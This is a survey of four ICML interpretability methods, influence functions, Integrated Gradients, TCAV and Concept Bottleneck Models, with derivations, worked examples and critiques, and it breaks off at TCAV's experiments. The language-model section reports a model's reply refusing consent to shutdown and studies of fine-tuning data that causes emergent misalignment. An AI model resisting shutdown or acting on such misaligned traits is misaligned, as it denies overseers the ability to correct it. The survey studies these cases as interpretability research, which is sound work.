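# Four interpretability papers at ICML, 2017 to 2020: influence functions, Integrated Gradients, TCAV and Concept Bottleneck Models

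## Background and influence functions: tracing a prediction to training examples

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine learning model gives the outputs it does. Between 2017 and 2020, four papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, each introduced a way to explain a neural network's predictions. Researchers still use and dispute all four methods.

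A neural network passes its input, such as an image, through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable numbers called parameters, and sends the results, called activations, to the next layer. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A loss function measures how far the network's output on an example is from the right answer, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and the training algorithm repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

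Three of the papers offer post hoc explanations, which a researcher computes for a trained network without changing it. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked which training examples a prediction depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to ask how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Kim and colleagues (2018) used a method called TCAV to ask whether a network uses a concept that people can name, such as "striped". Koh and colleagues (2020) instead built interpretability into the model. Their Concept Bottleneck Models first predict named concepts, then predict the label from those concepts alone, and they asked whether a network can predict well under this constraint.

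### From retraining to a formula

The direct way to measure the effect of one training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again and comparing the two models. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples takes 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang replaced these runs with an influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians had developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly on small datasets. The 2017 paper applied it to neural networks and won the Best Paper Award at ICML that year. The wider task of scoring training examples by how much each contributed to a model's behaviour is now called training data attribution.

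The derivation is short. Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Write the new minimum as θ̂ + Δ and approximate both gradients near θ̂ by straight lines:

[∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂)] + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

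Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. Keeping only terms proportional to ε and solving for Δ gives the influence of z on the parameters, per unit of extra weight:

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the parameters is −I(z)/n. The chain rule then gives the influence of z on the loss at a test example:

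I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that more weight on z would make the test prediction worse. The formula compares two gradients using the inverse Hessian, which enlarges the effect of an example that pushes the parameters in a direction where the loss on the other examples rises slowly. When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the formula for a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 looked helpful for recognising a test 7, although many were harmful.

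A small example shows where the estimate goes wrong. Take the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, one parameter θ, and a loss of half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, 4, and H is 1. At θ = 4 the gradient of the loss on the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is 6, meaning that more weight on 10 raises the mean. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −¼, which gives a predicted shift of −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2. The estimate falls short because the derivation dropped the term ε ∇²L. With that term kept, the curvature is 1 − ¼ = ¾, and −1.5 divided by ¾ is −2. For the mean of n points, the predicted shift is always (n−1)/n of the true one, so the error is 25% here and 0.1% with a thousand points.

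Estimating the change in test loss adds a second approximation. For a test value of 1, the loss at the fitted mean is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the predicted change is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The real change, from 4.5 to 0.5, is −4.

### Avoiding the Hessian

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is impractical to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used Hessian-vector products, a known technique for multiplying one example's Hessian by any vector without forming the matrix, in about the time it takes to compute one gradient. They used these products to approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once for each test example. Scoring each training example then requires only its gradient and a dot product.

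"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" uses two methods to compute H⁻¹v, both of which need only products of H with a vector. The method of conjugate gradients finds H⁻¹v as the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, but each step passes through the whole training set. Stochastic estimation is faster because each step uses the Hessian of one randomly drawn example in place of H. It starts from v and repeatedly replaces the current estimate h with v + (I − H)h. With a single parameter, curvature ½ and v = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, which is 1 divided by ½. The loss has to be scaled so that the sequence converges. On a set of 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate results with 50,000 draws, fewer than the number of images.

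The influence formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually break both assumptions. In some directions the loss may be flat, so H has no inverse, or it may curve downward, so the formula can give a parameter change in the wrong direction. Damping addresses both problems by adding a small number λ to every diagonal entry of H. This acts like a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, and if λ is large enough, it makes the curvature positive in every direction. Damping also has a drawback that became clear only later.

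### The original tests

For logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. The harder test used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. With λ = 0.01, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes after retraining, which is a good result for a very small network. That figure covers the 100 most influential examples, where the signal is strongest, and the retraining started from the trained parameters.

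In one application, a model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features and data from about 20,000 patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model began to misclassify children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a child. Influence scores for one misclassified child did reveal it, because the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.

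In a second case, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking emails one by one. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than starting with those with the highest loss or checking in random order. They also showed that imperceptible changes to a single training image could flip the prediction on 335 of 591 test images that an image classifier had got right.

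### Does the estimate match retraining?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, pointed out that the 2,616-parameter network was one of very few deep networks on which anyone had shown the method to work. They began with the Iris dataset, 150 flowers with four measurements each, because a network for it is small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They judged the estimates by rank correlation, which compares the order of the estimated effects with the order of the effects found by retraining.

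The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On Iris, the straight-line approximation itself was failing, and the approximate solver explained little of the drop. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, even the retraining results were noisy, so they can't serve as a reliable check on the estimates.

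In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) attributed the apparent fragility to flaws in the tests. They repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth; Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. They also objected to measuring accuracy by rank correlation, showing two cases with correlations of about 0.85 in which the estimates tracked the true changes in one but were badly wrong in the other. Finally, they criticized the shortcut of retraining from the trained parameters. On handwritten digits, the test loss fluctuated during this retraining, a sign that the network had left the minimum that the formula describes.

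The reply gives stronger reasons to doubt the Iris numbers than to trust influence functions. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. Fitting a last layer on fixed inputs is a convex problem however many layers lie beneath it, so their design may hide the effect of depth they were looking for. On larger image datasets, they too saw the correlation fall sharply as networks grew. They concluded, correctly, that flawed tests cannot show the explanations to be wrong, but such tests cannot confirm them either.

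In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) gave a better explanation of the mismatch with retraining by breaking it into five parts. Retraining normally starts from fresh random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones. Damping in the formula keeps the parameters near their trained values. If the original training stopped early, retraining continues it, so much of the change is unrelated to the removed example. These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network they tested. The remaining two parts, the straight-line approximation and the approximate solver, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

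So the formula fairly accurately computes a quantity other than the effect of retraining, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. This quantity describes how the finished network's parameters would move if they had to fit one example slightly worse, while the outputs on the training data and the parameters themselves stayed close to their present values. "Proximal" refers to keeping the parameters close. "Bregman" refers to the measure of distance between old and new outputs, which for common losses amounts to using the network's own predictions as the labels. Because a network always reproduces its own predictions perfectly, the quantity makes sense even for one whose training stopped early.

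Their comparison on handwritten digits used 20 randomly chosen examples per network. The figures are Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under three definitions of "removing" an example.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
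| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations over twenty examples are noisy, but the contrast is too large to be noise. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled data, never needed the exact effect of retraining. That seems right for the spam case, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to say that a model would have behaved differently had it never seen a document. Their account has nonetheless become the usual one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a classical repair of the original method, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to choose data for adjusting a language model's activations.

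Retraining is also an imperfect standard of truth because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data give different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore redefined influence as a change in the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An average-based score would miss the second example. They also proved, under assumptions that do not include a bowl-shaped loss, that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through every step of a long training run. This gives the method a justification in deep learning that the 2017 derivation could not.

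### Language models

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to a model with 52 billion. They treated each layer separately and approximated its share of the curvature by a product of two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. They then corrected the result. This method, EK-FAC, was about as accurate as the older iterative solver and far faster. They measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response, but said they had not tested how well that response captures what happens in training.

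Their best-known example is a reply in which an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared its theme, and the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many passages, which is evidence against typical outputs being copies of a few. Oddly, a training passage's influence dropped to nearly zero if it contained the key phrases in reverse order. These findings describe which passages ranked highest in a search of part of the training data, and nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model to check them.

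Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a controlled check on much smaller models in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence containing it from the training text. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full text and another on the filtered text. If only the model trained on the full text learned the property, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good attribution method should find them. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

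They ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced a correct test sentence than an incorrect twin, and counted how many of the top ten contained the property. The share depended heavily on what they were looking for:

- It reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" (as against "There are all cars").
- For words such as "anymore" that need a negative context, and for a rule of question formation, it was at most 51%.
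- For reflexives such as "himself" it was 30%.
- For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, it was at most 35% with one training text and 26% with another.

BM25, a keyword-matching formula used in search engines, found the reflexive sentences perfectly and tied with the best influence method on the question rule, but did worse on the rest. Of the three influence methods tested, the one closest to EK-FAC was the most consistent, and gradient similarity without the Hessian was the weakest.

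A miss in this test is not always a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and most of the misses in the grammar tests were related in a similar way. The misses for facts are harder to justify. In the models trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both of the things that a fact connects, while 66% mentioned just one. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four points, so for most facts the experiment did not isolate the cause. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they did not measure how much the results vary between runs.

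Some of the trouble may come from using a test loss as the query. The loss is computed on one particular string of words, so it tends to favour training examples with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) instead computes each training example's influence on a layer's activation along a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". Such a direction can be found, for instance, with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to read a property from activations. This method changes only the first gradient in the influence formula.

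Kowal and colleagues tested this on data that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly on subjects far from those it was fine-tuned on. Each of the four fine-tuning datasets was half harmless examples and half flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the most influential, retrained the model, and had another language model score it for evil. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, ranking by influence on the concept worked better than ranking by influence on the loss for all four datasets.

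The more accurate version took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, almost the same as the 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. A cruder, faster version drops both the Hessian and the gradients and measures how far each example's activations point along the concept direction. It took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time, and in many settings did about as well as ordinary influence functions. However, it can flag text that the model would have written anyway, which would change the model little in fine-tuning. Both versions also require the researcher to know in advance which trait to look for, whereas Koh and Liang's hospital example began with only a wrong prediction.

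## Integrated Gradients: dividing a prediction among input features

Feature attribution divides responsibility for a prediction among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question, whereas influence functions divide it among training examples. By 2017 researchers had several feature attribution methods but no reliable way to tell which was right. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explained why the obvious tests would not tell them. One test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and checks whether the network's score drops. But the score could drop only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. Another test has people draw a box around the object and measures how much of the attribution falls inside. But a network may really use the object's surroundings, so attribution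 outside the box isn't necessarily wrong. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, some of the attribution fell on the leaf.

A bad result in such a test could come from the altered data, the network or the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish these causes. They therefore listed axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

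### The axioms

The axioms refer to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of signal. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image. For text, they set every number in the vectors that represent the words to zero.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" treats two axioms as fundamental. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the network gives them different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Implementation Invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their layers compute the output differently.

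The gradient of the output with respect to the input violates Sensitivity. An example is the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so x gets no credit. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, which drop negative signals on the way back through the layers, also violate Sensitivity.

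DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid the flat-region problem by working with differences from a baseline, but they break Implementation Invariance. Consider these two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input and differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the inner ReLU. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLift gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

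Four further axioms narrow the choice:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
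- Dummy, which the 2017 paper calls Sensitivity(b): a feature that never affects the output gets zero.

### From a path to a sum

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradient along the way. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the network's output for the class in question and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and each feature's attribution is its own term in the sum.

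For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the path from 0 to 2 consists of the points 2α, with α running from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its integral over α is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output.

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check because the attributions should add up to the change in output. If they do not, the user can add points. In the example above, 20 points give 0.9 (taking the gradient at the kink as 0) and 300 give 0.993. The check detects only numerical error, so attributions that pass it can still mislead someone about how the network behaves.

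### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Economists had studied the same mathematics as a way to divide a project's cost among its participants, and Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley rule. The main alternative, Shapley-Shubik, switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

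Integrated Gradients and Shapley-Shubik can give very different attributions. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path, x₁ = α and x₂ = 3α, so x₁ is the smaller. The gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁. Under Shapley-Shubik, switching x₁ first leaves the minimum at 0, and switching x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets it. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

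Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Integrated Gradients correctly identifies x₁ as the feature that limits the output, but x₂ still matters despite its attribution of zero, because setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Another example favours Integrated Gradients more clearly. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 2, Shapley-Shubik again divides the output equally. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, in proportion to the number of times each feature enters the product, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

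The more practical argument against Shapley-Shubik was the amount of computation it needs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and evaluating even one ordering of them takes 10,000 runs of the network. The method also evaluates mixtures of input and baseline that may look very unlike the training data.

### What the first applications found

Most of the original applications showed attributions that looked sensible. For a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, Integrated Gradients assigned positive attribution to the edges of lesions and negative attribution to their interiors. In English-to-German translation, it attributed "morgen" mostly to "morning". For a network that predicted what type of answer a question requires, the attributions identified "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer and suggested a less obvious rule, that "total number"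 is also a sign of one. They also showed that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

The chemistry result is the most convincing, because the attributions led the researchers to a fault that they could confirm by inspecting the network's architecture. The networks predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target, from features of its atoms and of pairs of atoms. In one architecture, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, which was suspicious because an atom's surroundings should matter. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. As a result, all atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond contributed identically to the prediction.

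### The baseline problem

Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a feature with the same value in the input as in the baseline gets zero attribution, whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed this on a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal received no attribution. The paper also described a hypothetical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no attribution for the prediction of high risk, though such a reading would be fatal.

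To some extent this is intended, since a feature that is absent should not get credit. The trouble is that black, or zero, often carries information. Other baselines bring problems of their own:

- The valid image farthest from the input avoids zero differences, but it contains a lot of information about the input and so does not represent absence.
- A blurred copy of the input favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change.
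- Random noise will match some pixels by chance and give them almost no attribution.

Averaging over many random baselines removes most of the chance matches. But the user must then choose a distribution of baselines, which, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge, may only postpone the problem. A TensorFlow tutorial uses a simpler method, averaging the results from a black and a white baseline. Probably no baseline suits every use, because an attribution explains why the output differs from the output at one particular baseline. It makes little sense unless that baseline is named.

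### Is it the only possible method?

The 2017 paper argued in two steps that the axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, but both steps turned out to be wrong as stated. The first was that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy Completeness, Linearity, Dummy and Implementation Invariance. The second was that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

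The first relied on a theorem about cost sharing, in which serving more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. This doesn't hold for neural networks, where raising a pixel's value can lower the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that attribution along a path that doubles back also satisfies the four axioms but falls outside the class the theorem describes. The paper repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature gets a negative attribution if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. The methods that satisfy all five axioms are averages over paths that never double back, and these methods include Shapley-Shubik.

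In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021), Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. Symmetry preservation applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In other cases, the path can bend without violating symmetry preservation, and they constructed such a path. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line.

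Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that the method is unique under other sets of axioms. One set adds the requirement that attributions stay the same when units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Together with symmetry, this requirement leaves the straight line as the only choice among single paths that never double back. The method therefore has a sound mathematical characterisation, but only for someone who accepts the axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method. These proofs also don't establish whether the attributions help anyone predict what a network will do.

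### Small changes and random weights

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to an image that a person would not notice and that altered the saliency map, which shows how much importance each pixel gets, without changing the predicted label. For a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. Even when they shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three feature attribution methods they tested. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack deliberately, perhaps because it averages gradients over a path.

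Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the fragility to the network. If a tiny change to the input changes the network's gradients, an accurate map should change too. By this argument the method is correct, but a fragile map is still little help to a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy.

A different worry is that a map may change too little. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal. Guided backpropagation hardly changed at all. For Integrated Gradients the result depended on how they measured it:

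- The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution, ignoring sign, stayed similar.
- With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels showed a similar pattern. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) again explains much of this. With a black baseline, this factor is the image itself, so multiplying it by almost any gradients produces something that looks like the image. A recognisable bird in the map is therefore very weak evidence that the network recognised a bird. Many published maps discard the sign of the attributions, which is the part that depended most on the trained weights.

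Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test's outcome depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so the correct map for a trained network may well resemble the map for a random one. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, even guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. They tested only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so their result does not show that Integrated Gradients would pass, but it weakens the case for using the test to rule methods out.

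Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) added a technical reason in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Neurons with large activations tend to keep a strong effect on the output even with the layers above them randomised, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative noise maps score well on the test.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

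The most serious criticism is that people can draw false conclusions from an attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an attribution does not reliably show how a model uses a feature. For example, a positive attribution for income in a loan model does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the score, nor does a zero attribution for a watermark on an X-ray guarantee that the model ignores it. Their co-authors include Pang Wei Koh, who co-wrote the influence function paper, and Been Kim, who introduced TCAV.

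A function of one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 by the halfway point, then falls steadily to 1 at the input. By completeness, the attribution is 1, the same as for the function F(x) = x. But a small increase in x from the input lowers the output of the first function and raises the output of the second.

The theorem extends this to any attribution method that satisfies Completeness and a form of Linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. It makes two main assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user asks about, which is nearly always true. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks are. Under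 these assumptions, any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution value. A user who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether the output will move, or in which direction.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images every method was near chance, so those experiments don't show that Integrated Gradients is worse than the others. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports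 a related impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

The results suggest another reading of the first worked example, in which the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2. The gradient of 0 is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether a small change in x would alter the output, though Sundararajan and colleagues counted it as a failure. Integrated Gradients gives 1, which accounts for the difference between the output at 0 and the output at 2. Much of the trouble comes from using either number for the other purpose.

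Attributions still show how the output responds to each feature if the model is linear, and they can suggest what to check, as they did for the chemistry network. For very small changes to a feature, the plain gradient is reliable. For larger ones, the user can change the feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

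### Later uses, and circuits inside language models

Integrated Gradients has become a standard tool despite these objections. Captum, the interpretability library for PyTorch, includes it, and researchers have used it to study how molecules bind to proteins.

The method also works inside a network. A researcher can follow each hidden neuron's activation along the path from baseline to input and add up the change in output that passes through it, a quantity called conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues tested it on an image classifier by switching neurons off, which gives much stronger evidence than looking at an attribution map. In an early convolutional layer, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the neurons with the highest conductance first. Removing the lowest first preserved accuracy better than removing neurons in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.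 They also ranked neurons by their contribution to the attribution on one of two traffic lights in a photograph. When they removed the top 1%, the attribution moved to the other light and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996.

Researchers now use the same idea to find circuits in language models, which are small sets of internal components and connections that carry out a task. The direct method replaces the activation on one connection with its value from a slightly altered prompt and measures the change in output, but a model has too many connections to test one by one. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, but it can miss important connections where the gradient is near zero, the same problem that motivated Integrated Gradients. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) therefore averaged the gradients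 over several points between the altered prompt and the original. The resulting circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour better than those found with a single gradient. The altered prompt serves as the baseline, and it is easier to justify than a black image because the researcher chooses it to differ only in the respect under study. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods were among the best at finding circuits, along with methods that learn which connections to keep.

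## TCAV: testing whether a network uses a human concept

Integrated Gradients divides a prediction among pixels or words, but people often want to know whether a network uses a property that no single pixel represents, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim's slides for a talk of the same title give the example of a photograph that a network labels as a cash machine. A saliency map highlights pixels, but the viewer has to guess whether the person in the picture or the person's glasses mattered, and whether the same holds for other pictures of cash machines.

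### The procedure

The user picks one layer of a trained network and then takes five steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the concept's side.
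4. For each image of the class in question, compute how fast the class's logit rises as the activations move along the CAV. This directional derivative is the dot product of the CAV and the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations.
5. Count the share of images with a positive derivative. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra images give these results:

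| Gradient of the zebra logit | Derivative along the CAV |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0.5, −0.2) | 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28 |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.24 + 0.06 = −0.18 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score measures how consistently the concept raises the logit, not by how much. If every gradient were a hundred times smaller, stripes would have almost no effect on the logit, but the score would still be 0.75.

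This becomes extreme in the last layer before the logits, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations and so has the same gradient for every image. Any direction not exactly perpendicular to that gradient scores either 0 or 1, however weak its effect.

Even a classifier trained on two random sets of images produces a CAV and a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They discard concepts that fail. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that the released code instead compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random images. Either test can rule out a chance result, but a tiny effect will pass if its sign is consistent enough.

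Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs. A relative CAV separates them by replacing the random images with examples of the other concept. For stripes, the replacements might be images of dotted and meshed textures. A high score then means that moving toward stripes and away from dots and meshes raises the logit, which is narrower than the claim that stripes matter.

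### The original experiments

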